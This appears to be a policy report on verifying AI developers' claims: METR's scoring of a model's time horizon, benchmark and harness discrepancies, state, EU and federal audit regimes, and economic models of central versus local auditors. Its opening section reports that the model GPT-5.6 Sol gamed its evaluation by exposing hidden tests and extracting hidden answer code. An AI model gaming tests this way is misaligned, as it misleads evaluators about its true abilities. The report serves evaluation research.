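The nonprofit evaluator METR measures models by their "50% time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. It isn't the time the model spends working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

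P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some intermediate submissions, Sol included code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways:

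| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, from the same runs of the same model. An invented example shows how a marking rule can cause such a gap. If b is 1, the horizon implied by a single group of tasks is t × p/(1 − p), where t is the time the tasks take people and p is the model's success rate. Suppose a model completes 40% of 16-hour tasks without cheating. Its horizon is then 10.7 hours. If it cheats on another 20% and the auditor counts those as successes, the horizon becomes 24 hours. At a success rate of 90%, it would be 144 hours, although no task in the group took longer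 than 16. Very long horizons are extrapolated from how rarely a model fails the longest tasks available, so re-marking a few attempts can change them greatly.

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. It may also make the model look more capable than it is. If Sol tended to cheat on tasks it could not otherwise solve, discarding those attempts would remove many of its likely failures.

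None of these treatments is clearly right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure shows how much Sol does within the rules, but gives it no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly if the loophole had been closed. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer the same as writing the software. In a cybersecurity evaluation, though, extracting hidden source code might be the capability the auditor wanted to measure.

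The confidence intervals don't account for this choice. The 11.3-hour estimate falls below the interval for discarded attempts, and the 71-hour estimate falls above the interval for METR's usual rule. An auditor who published only one row would make the result seem far more certain than the evidence allows.

Agreeing on how to score runs that involve cheating would not remove the disagreement either, because someone still has to decide which runs those are. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had AI models judge whether agents had used them. In the family of tasks where two judges agreed least, one found cheating in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. METR believes that the prompts in a harness and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

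METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion partly on its own test, and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the developer, had shared.

### An earlier gap: o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, original mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that built the benchmark, published its own result of about 10% the following April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

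Several things had changed between the two tests. Crouse notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of o3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal harness or more computation per problem, or that the results may differ because the problem sets did, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's runs and offers these only as possibilities. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives firmer evidence for two of the causes. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, and indicated that the preview had used a level of computation not available in the released version.

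The change of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 failed all 110 additional problems, it would still have scored 15.5%.

The gap recurred with a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported that it solved over 32% of FrontierMath at high effort with a Python tool, a result OpenAI called provisional. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch's own run at high effort. He noted that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini had each included two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, and that Epoch did not know what the higher scores meant. He thought they might reflect extreme computation, tools, the harness or majority voting over many attempts. If so, OpenAI and Epoch roughly agreed about performance in ordinary use and differed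 over how much extra computation or assistance to give the model.

Many people at the time suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's solutions, because it had paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and can see the solutions to all but 50. If OpenAI had trained a model on those solutions, the model should do worse on the problems Epoch held back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* made that comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, a much later model. In the main set, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the held-out ones. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results give no sign that OpenAI cheated with GPT-5.4, but they don't show whether it did with o3.

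### How much harnesses matter in general

Large harness effects are common in tests of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a software-engineering benchmark with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. OpenAI's o3-mini page shows a larger difference on a similar benchmark, with 39% for an open harness and 61% for an internal one meant to draw out the model's full ability.

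On some benchmarks, the choice of harness seems to determine which model scores highest. This matters more than a change in scores that leaves the ranking the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far rankings agree when only the harness changes. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the results ranged from 0.151 for a web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 for one on reproducing scientific results. The uncertainty is wide, and the lower figure could be anything from almost 0 to 0.58. A smaller experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also found changes in ranking, although with only 15 tasks per setting.

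*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), by contrast, found only small harness effects. It compared three models on 36 AI research tasks, using Claude Code, each model's native harness and an open-source alternative. The best score from three attempts changed by at most 0.035 for any model, and the ranking never changed. All of these were well-developed coding harnesses, whereas ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately minimal. Most likely, harness effects are small between mature tools and large when one harness lacks something a model depends on. An auditor testing a new model may not know what the model depends on.

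### What a common protocol fixes and what it misses

A common protocol tests every developer's model on the same tasks, with the same tools, limits and marking rules. This removes one source of variation in scores that is unrelated to the models, and it stops developers or their auditors from trying settings until a score looks right. For this reason, Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models, but it recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the most capable models can do.

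Testing models in the same way can still put some at a disadvantage. A harness that discards reasoning lowers scores more for a model trained to rely on that reasoning than for one trained to write everything down. A central auditor using that harness would rank models consistently, but another equally reasonable harness might reverse the ranking. Similarly, ten auditors who all assume 40% utilisation when estimating training compute can agree and still be wrong.

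A standard test set-up can also fail. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro, requests from its testing software kept timing out, so staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. The model scored 31% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, where the previous record was 19%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. An auditor required to use the standard set-up would have had to report a failed test or an artificially low score.

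Auditors need some information that isn't public. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought (its unedited reasoning), a version of the model without the usual safeguards, a guide to setting up its Codex harness and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It adds that a conventional test before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade the developer's monitoring, and that finding out would take deep access to internal systems. Embedded evaluators might get such access, and so might a central body with the legal power to demand it.

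Elicitation errors mostly understate what a model can do. A genuine success shows that the model can do a task, while a failure may only show that the auditor didn't find the right set-up. So when several auditors test a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, their highest valid score is more informative than their average. This gives local auditors with different methods a real advantage, although a central body could get much of it by running several harnesses itself. But taking the highest score without checking that it was valid would have given Sol a horizon of over 270 hours.

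### Would disclosing the protocol be enough?

If auditors disclose their protocols, readers can at least see why results differ. Differences in scoring are the easiest to resolve afterwards, because an auditor who keeps full transcripts can let others rescore them under another rule, much as METR calculated three horizons from one set of runs.

Differences in harness are harder to deal with, because no one can work out from a description what a model would have scored under other conditions. If one auditor tests Astra with the Provider Adapter and another tests a rival with the Standard harness, readers can learn from disclosure that the two scores aren't comparable, but they still can't compare the models. To make a comparison possible, both auditors need to run at least one common test. Each can then add the set-up it believes gets the most out of the model. ARC Prize now reports results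 from both kinds of harness for this reason. Its best Astra runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000, which is affordable for an audit of a frontier developer.

The disclosure also has to be much fuller than is now usual. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) describes changes to the scores on OpenAI's launch page. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% in little more than a day. The FrontierMath score shown for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't even give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

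Some details have to stay private. Publishing FrontierMath's questions would let developers train on them, and Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the ones OpenAI owns. Benchmarks also change while keeping the same name. Epoch raised FrontierMath's token limit tenfold in November 2025, and in June 2026 it corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Auditors who used different versions would need to repeat their tests, and someone has to maintain the versions.

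The settings an auditor reports may also differ from the ones the model actually ran with. When Epoch ran an open model through several hosting companies, it found that one route failed to pass on the requested reasoning effort, so "low", "medium" and "high" all gave the same performance. An auditor using that route could have reported the wrong settings in good faith. If every auditor tested the same reference model from time to time, such faults would probably show up as outlying results.

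Clear labels don't always stop people from comparing results from different harnesses. ARC Prize had clearly marked its two Astra results, but the comparison that spread set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the outlet's own launch coverage had also made the mismatched comparison.

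Several auditors could produce comparable results without one central tester if they use the same reference test, state which version they ran, and keep transcripts that someone else can inspect. A central body would still be useful for writing the test and checking that auditors ran it properly, but it would not have to test every model itself.

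## Who checks these claims now?

As of December 2026, no law requires anyone to check a developer's training compute figure. The European Commission has the power to check one. California, New York and Illinois leave developers to determine for themselves whether a model has passed the compute threshold. Only Illinois will require an outside audit, starting in 2028, but that audit covers other duties. Outsiders examine capability claims more often than compute claims, usually at the developer's invitation.

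| Regime | Who reports the compute figure | Must anyone verify it? | Who chooses the verifier | Powers of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU *AI Act* | The developer, to the Commission | No, but the Commission may | The Commission | Documents, the model, source code |
| California | Nobody | No | The developer, if it wants an audit | None specific to compute |
| New York | Nobody, unless the state asks | No | No verifier | None specific to compute |
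| Illinois | Nobody, unless the state asks | No | The developer | The auditor sees what the audit of other duties needs |
| White House Accord | Nobody | No | The developer | Whatever the developer grants |
| UK and US testing institutes | Nobody | No | The institutes do their own testing | By agreement |

### The European Union

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. A provider whose model passes the threshold notifies the Commission, relying on its own estimate and method. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to confirm the estimate.

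Providers below the threshold have to keep records too. Article 53 and Annex XI require them to document the computation and time used in training, and to give the AI Office these records on request. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model becomes general-purpose at roughly 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. The smaller invented developer, whose two estimates fall on either side of 10^25, sends no notification if it believes the lower one, but the figure should still be on file. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this paperwork unless the model has systemic risk, so their exemption can depend on the compute figure that is in doubt.

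The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, the office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92, or the Commission may appoint independent experts to do it. They can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

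Article 92 covers access to models and does not mention data centres, job logs or power meters. The AI Office could probably obtain logs as "further information" under Article 91, which would let it add up chip-hours and compare the two standard estimates without leaving Brussels. But these articles give it no express right to enter a data centre, count the chips or attach a meter. Its powers are therefore better suited to resolving a dispute about a declared run than to finding an undeclared one.

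The Commission can also avoid arguments about utilisation by designating a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of parameters, the size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the annex, it can use the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training instead of a count of operations. A developer that has trimmed its total to just under 10^25 operations could still have its model designated. An exact count therefore matters less than in the American states, where the number of operations alone decides whether a general-purpose model is a frontier model.

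Checking of capability claims is less centralised. Providers may sign the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. The Code calls for signatories to use independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found no qualified evaluator. The provider picks the evaluator, and the AI Office can retest the model if it doubts the result.

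### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. None of these documents has to state the training compute. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but nobody is responsible for checking whether a developer that filed nothing should have filed.

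The revenue part of the test is easier to check because financial auditors already examine large companies' revenue. No established profession does the same for FLOP.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that might help to create one. The first sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Under the second, the state's Government Operations Agency will give some auditors a higher status, "independent verification organization", if they can show expertise in assessing AI risks, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

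Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the framework as voluntary. The main incentive is legal protection. If someone sues a developer over harm its model caused, the court may treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive.

A check of training compute may or may not count as a covered AI audit, which is defined as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. A procedure for counting compute arguably fits, since the count decides whether SB 53 applies. But a developer that only wants confirmation that it is under the threshold could say that it has no duties to comply with, and might then be free to hire an unregistered firm.

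The independence rules are moderately strict. Registered auditors may not audit a company if they have a financial or business interest likely to impair their objectivity, and they may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months afterwards. According to a guide to the two laws on Mondaq (2026), an audit firm may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so another auditor could in principle redo an old calculation.

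The report goes to the client. The state agency can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Members of the public can report misconduct. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules because the California Board of Accountancy already oversees them.

Under SB 813, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency decides whether they are good enough. Two designated organisations could therefore measure the same thing differently, both with the state's approval. The bill requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where feasible, partly to make results comparable, and to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Each designated organisation must also send the agency and the Legislature a yearly summary of its methods.

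The agency will set standards for auditors and can suspend or withdraw their accreditation for conflicts of interest, poor documentation, misrepresentation or cybersecurity lapses. But SB 813 does not require it to repeat any audits or inspect a sample of them, so it may not notice an auditor that is honest and keeps good records but is consistently wrong.

Newsom brought some of these dates forward on 18 September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months sooner than SB 813 required, and open the register by 1 December 2027, 13 months sooner than AB 1405 required. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

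The order also asked the agency to advise, by 16 November 2026, on four possible changes to the law. One would place designated verification organisations inside every large developer to carry out periodic audits, somewhat like the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to admit. Another would require independent verification of the developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, to standards that a verification organisation considers adequate. The auditors would then approve the yardstick as well as apply it. And because these documents need not contain a compute figure, an auditor could verify every word of them without learning whether the developer had counted correctly. (The other two changes concern a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of reportable incidents.)

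### New York

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. These developers must file identifying details and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The law does not require independent audits or routine reporting of training compute.

New York may still have the basis for a central auditor. The department already examines banks and insurers, and the new office can make rules under the Act. The office could probably ask developers for compute figures, and perhaps for the records behind them, without a change in the law. It would need staff who could judge the answers, and bank examiners have no particular training in chip utilisation.

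### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it follows the same core template as the California and New York laws. It adds a yearly audit, required from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The provisions below come from the engrossed bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website, and a summary of the signed act on Mondaq (2026) agrees with it on the main points.

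The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the safety framework, the transparency reports, the regular summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. The definition of a frontier model, including its compute threshold, is in Section 5, which the audit does not cover.

This makes the audit circular for compute, because a developer hires an auditor only after accepting that the law covers it. Suppose the larger invented developer, whose run is under the threshold at 40% utilisation and over it at 45%, has no bigger model and settles on 40%. It then has no frontier model, so it doesn't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor, and nobody outside the company has looked at the utilisation figure. The problem doesn't arise for a company whose runs are many times the threshold.

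The state has a few indirect ways to test such a claim. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The statement must include names, addresses, owners and contacts, but the agency designs the form and can require more, so it could add a line for training compute. A company that fails to correct false information on the form can be fined $1,000 a day. These measures would help with developers that admit to having a frontier model, but would do little about one that files no statement.

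Another possible source is an employee who knows the real total. The Act protects "covered employees" who report violations, but it defines them as people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who run the training cluster and know how much it computed may well fall outside that group. They would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which the Act leaves in place.

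The ban on false statements does little to check compute claims. It applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about the developer's compliance with its own framework. A wrong compute total does not clearly fall into either category, and the ban excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Competent engineers can disagree about utilisation by several percentage points, so a developer near the threshold would have little trouble showing that the figure it chose was reasonable.

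Once appointed, an auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets, but they favour an auditor who spends a long time on site. They would also make a compute check harder to repeat later, because the auditor might not be able to take the logs away.

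The auditor's report must describe its methods, the information it reviewed, its conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days and sends the same copy to the agency and the Attorney General. The audit has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have had these for decades, but AI auditors are still writing theirs, so two firms could meet the requirement with rather different audits.

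Only the Attorney General can enforce the penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the EU, a company with $10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $300 million.

### The federal government

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the US Department of Commerce of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The developers supplied the compute figures themselves. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and federal policy has since relied mostly on voluntary commitments.

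The main auditing arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, each company should have four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls cover what models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access to other systems. Training compute is not listed.

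Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. According to the National Law Review, it also has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be or whether anyone publishes the findings. It carries no penalties, the Review adds, and no federal agency supervises compliance. Each company can choose its own auditor, agree the scope of the work and keep the report private.

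Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have the board committees meet to review compliance.

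The companies hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may agree to assess controls without knowing what those controls have to achieve. At first, six auditors could be working to six different standards. Even if someone published their conclusions, readers would have trouble comparing one company with another. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly and develop shared standards, which may in time make the audits more alike.

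The Accord probably can't replace the Illinois audit either, because it is voluntary. Illinois will let a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

None of the federal proposals that Baker McKenzie lawyer Jonathan Tam surveyed in late November 2026 had become law, according to a summary of Tam (2026). They include bipartisan bills for independent audits, incident reporting and evaluations before deployment. The FRONTIER Act is a bill of this kind and imposes no duties yet. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

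### The government testing institutes

Two government bodies test frontier models directly. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It examines whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, how well the model can act without supervision, and how easily users can bypass its safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also assesses foreign models, and published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025.

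Neither can compel a developer to cooperate. The institutes get early access through agreements with the companies, which may offer more access to some models than to others. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's agreement because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the leading American developers generally keep theirs secret.

Neither institute checks training compute, as far as their published reports show. Their agreements cover testing models rather than inspecting training records. Testing a finished model would not reveal how much compute was used to train it, because developers can reach similar capabilities with very different amounts.

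The institutes do offer a small example of central auditors working in parallel. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each ran its own tests for similar risks. This widened the range of tasks, but a difference between their scores could have come from either the tests or the testers, so the exercise could not show which institute was more accurate.

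### Central, distributed and mixed

Of these regimes, only the EU has a central body that receives compute figures and has explicit powers to question them. New York has a central supervisor but no audit. The UK and US institutes are also central, in that each applies its own tests to models from several developers, but they test only capabilities and need the developers' consent.

Auditing is distributed under both the Illinois arrangement and the White House Accord, with each developer finding its own auditor. Illinois mainly receives reports, and the federal government does not receive them. Calling either one a system of local auditors would be premature, because neither guarantees that an auditor will stay long enough to know a developer well. A firm could visit for three weeks a year, or a different firm could come each time.

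California's design is mixed. The state will decide who may audit, and developers will decide whether to hire an auditor and which one. The EU's checks on capabilities are also mixed, since developers choose their external evaluators and the AI Office can retest the same model.

In all the distributed arrangements, and in California's, the developer also chooses the auditor and normally pays for the audit. If audits in Illinois were lenient, that would therefore be weak evidence that having several auditors was the cause.

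The regimes will overlap by 2028. In the same year, a large developer selling models in both Europe and the United States might have an Illinois audit, an Accord audit and perhaps an AI Office evaluation. One firm could do both American audits. If different firms did them, their reports would offer a rare chance to see whether independent auditors of the same developer agree. But only the Illinois auditor's report has to be published, and the developer can redact it first.

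## What does economic theory predict about central and local auditors?

Nobody has yet compared central and local auditors on the same training runs, so predictions about which would be more accurate have to come from theory. Economists have asked for decades who in an organisation should gather information and who should act on it, and several have applied the question to bank supervisors. Their models show when a central body should do better and when local ones should.

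### Knowledge that is hard to send

The classic argument for local knowledge was made about economic planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that central planners could never gather all the knowledge they needed, because much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty, and someone on a factory floor knows which machine is idle. Hayek thought central planners could not get this knowledge from statistics, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in important ways.

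A total of chip-hours has the same weakness, because it lumps together productive training, crashes and failed experiments. Hayek also argued that local knowledge matters because circumstances change. If they stayed the same, planners would only have to learn them once. AI developers change their workloads constantly, which strengthens the case for an auditor who stays close to the developer.

His argument has limits, though. He accepted that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to hold scientific knowledge, and converting a complete job log into FLOP relies on something closer to that kind of knowledge. He also thought that the person on the spot could not decide alone, and needed to know how local facts fitted into the wider picture. Prices supply that information in a market, but auditors have no equivalent. An auditor who has seen only one developer's cluster can't tell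 whether 45% utilisation is unusual unless someone else collects figures from other developers.

In *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (a 2000 working paper, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002), Stein asks how working in a hierarchy affects people's willingness to gather soft information. He imagines a company with two divisions, each with two possible projects. Every project is equally likely to be good or bad, and the company has four units of money to invest. A division manager can find out which projects are good, but only with effort.

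If the divisions are separate firms, each manager always has two units of capital to invest, so the manager can use any knowledge gained from research. In a single firm, the chief executive may move the money to a division that looks more promising. A manager with only soft information cannot prove the case for keeping the money, so the research is wasted. Managers expect this and do less research.

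As an invented example, suppose a good project returns 10 from one unit of money and 18 from two, while a bad one returns 4 from one unit. If nobody does research, the two divisions together earn 28 on average. If each manager knows which projects are good but no money moves between divisions, they earn 32. A planner who knew everything and could move money freely would earn 33. Local knowledge therefore accounts for four-fifths of the possible gain. That proportion is the same for any returns that fit Stein's assumptions, as long as there are two divisions with two projects each.

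Staff time is the scarce resource in auditing. A central body has an advantage because it can move inspectors to whichever developer looks most suspicious. But inspectors who expect to be moved soon have less reason to learn what one developer means by terms such as "exploratory".

The result reverses when information is hard. Managers who can prove their case work harder in a hierarchy, because a convincing report may win their division more money. Stein adds that they may write too many reports and gather too little soft information. A central auditing body could have the same problem if it judged its inspectors by their paperwork. Stein (2015), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Role of Small Firms*, cites some supporting evidence from banking. Liberti and Mian studied loan applications within a single bank and found that decisions relied less on the loan officer's own judgement and more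 on objective data when applications had to go further up the hierarchy.

### How central control affects the search for information

Central control can discourage local staff from looking for information even when they could easily pass it on. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows this with a model in which a boss and a subordinate have to choose one of several projects and may prefer different ones. Each can make an effort to learn what the projects are worth. If the boss learns, she picks her favourite. If she doesn't, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly would be worse. In that case, she has formal authority (the right to decide), but the subordinate has real authority (effective control over the decision).

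Let E be the chance that the boss becomes informed, and let b be the subordinate's benefit from his own favourite project. He gets a fraction β of that benefit from the boss's favourite. His gain from becoming informed is then:

- (1 − E) × b if the boss has the right to decide;
- (1 − βE) × b if he has it.

The subordinate gains more from his effort when he makes the decision than when the boss does, as long as their preferences differ at all. If E is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for example, the gain is 0.4b when the boss decides and 0.7b when the subordinate does. The boss also studies the projects less once she has handed over the decision, which increases the subordinate's incentive further. The drawback for the boss is that he will sometimes choose a project she would have rejected.

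Disagreement also affects what the subordinate shares. Suppose he has early information that would make the boss's own research easier. Aghion and Tirole find that he gains from sharing it only if β is greater than his own chance of becoming informed. Otherwise he does better to withhold it and hope she has to rely on him. So a well-informed local auditor that disagrees with the central body has the most reason to withhold what it knows.

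Aghion and Tirole point out that the model describes work in which nobody knows the right action in advance. When everyone knows what counts as misconduct, as with tax evasion, closer monitoring makes people behave better. An audit involves both kinds of work, so the model fits only part of it. A central body can easily check whether a local auditor compared the chips' serial numbers with the inventory, and doing so should make the auditor more careful. But it can't write a checklist for noticing that a cluster's restarts look odd, and close control is more likely to discourage the curiosity this takes.

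*Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) applies similar reasoning to bank supervision, where the banks being supervised also react. In its model, banks choose how much risk to take, and a local supervisor chooses how hard to inspect them. Inspecting harder makes the supervisor more likely to discover a bank's true position. Intervening in a risky bank has a downside for the supervisor, perhaps because it damages the supervisor's reputation or a company that the country is proud of. This downside matters more to the local supervisor than to the central one. Under centralisation, the local supervisor still inspects and must report truthfully, but the central supervisor decides whether to intervene.

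Carletti and colleagues find that local supervisors inspect less under this arrangement only when their disagreement with the central supervisor is large, because their findings may lead to interventions that they oppose. When the disagreement is small, they inspect more. The central supervisor's tougher standards lead some banks to stop complying and risk detection, so there are more banks that even the local supervisor would want to catch.

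In one of Carletti and colleagues' numerical examples, the central supervisor's cost of intervention is about half the local one's. A local supervisor who decides alone discovers a bank's true position 4.1% of the time. When the central supervisor decides, the local one discovers it 1.5% of the time at best, and the banks take more risk despite the tougher standards. In another possible outcome of the same example, the local supervisor does not inspect at all. These numbers illustrate what can happen and are not estimates for real banks.

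A training run near a legal threshold could create the same problem. Suppose a local auditor thinks the compute used to generate a developer's synthetic data should not count toward the threshold, but expects the central body to count it. The auditor may be honest about everything it finds and still not look very hard for the logs that show how much was used. A rule requiring truthful reporting would not help, because the auditor would have found nothing to report.

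### When cheap knowledge outweighs bias

Economists have also modelled the choice between central, local and joint bank supervision. In the basic version, one supervisor watches one bank and decides whether to close it early. The supervisor sees a noisy signal of what the bank's investments will eventually return, and doubling the supervisor's effort halves the variance of the noise.

The model assumes that supervising a bank is harder for a central supervisor than for a local one, because the central supervisor is further from the bank, both geographically and culturally. It also assumes that the local supervisor, unlike the central one, is biased against closing the bank and would close it only if the expected benefit exceeded some private loss, such as the loss of a future job in banking. Under joint supervision, both gather information and the central supervisor decides.

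| Extra cost of information for the central supervisor | Bias of the local supervisor | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Local supervisor alone |
| Moderate | Moderate | Both gather information, and the central supervisor decides |
| Small | Large | Central supervisor alone |

In this model, bias makes the local supervisor too slow to act on bad news. It also reduces the supervisor's effort to find such news, since information is worth less to someone reluctant to use it. A biased auditor may therefore also be poorly informed, which would remove the main reason for having a local one.

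Under joint supervision, each supervisor does less when the other does more, so limiting the size of the central supervisor can help. The local supervisor then has to do more, and it does the work more cheaply. Joint supervision also means paying fixed setup costs twice, so it is more worthwhile for risky banks than for safe ones.

A central body could instead decide case by case who should inspect. *Monitoring the Supervisors* (2013) models a central supervisor that first gets some information about a bank, for instance from a stress test, and then sends either a local or a central examiner. Local examiners cost less but ignore harm to other countries. The best choice depends on how serious that harm is, how opaque the bank is and how specialised its assets are. For training compute, the central body could start with the check of total chip-hours described earlier and then choose examiners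 only for the developers it did not clear.

### Bias and noise in numbers

None of these models gives a figure for an auditor's error, but the mean squared error described earlier can show how bias and noise trade off. Its square root is the typical size of an error:

total error = √(bias² + noise²)

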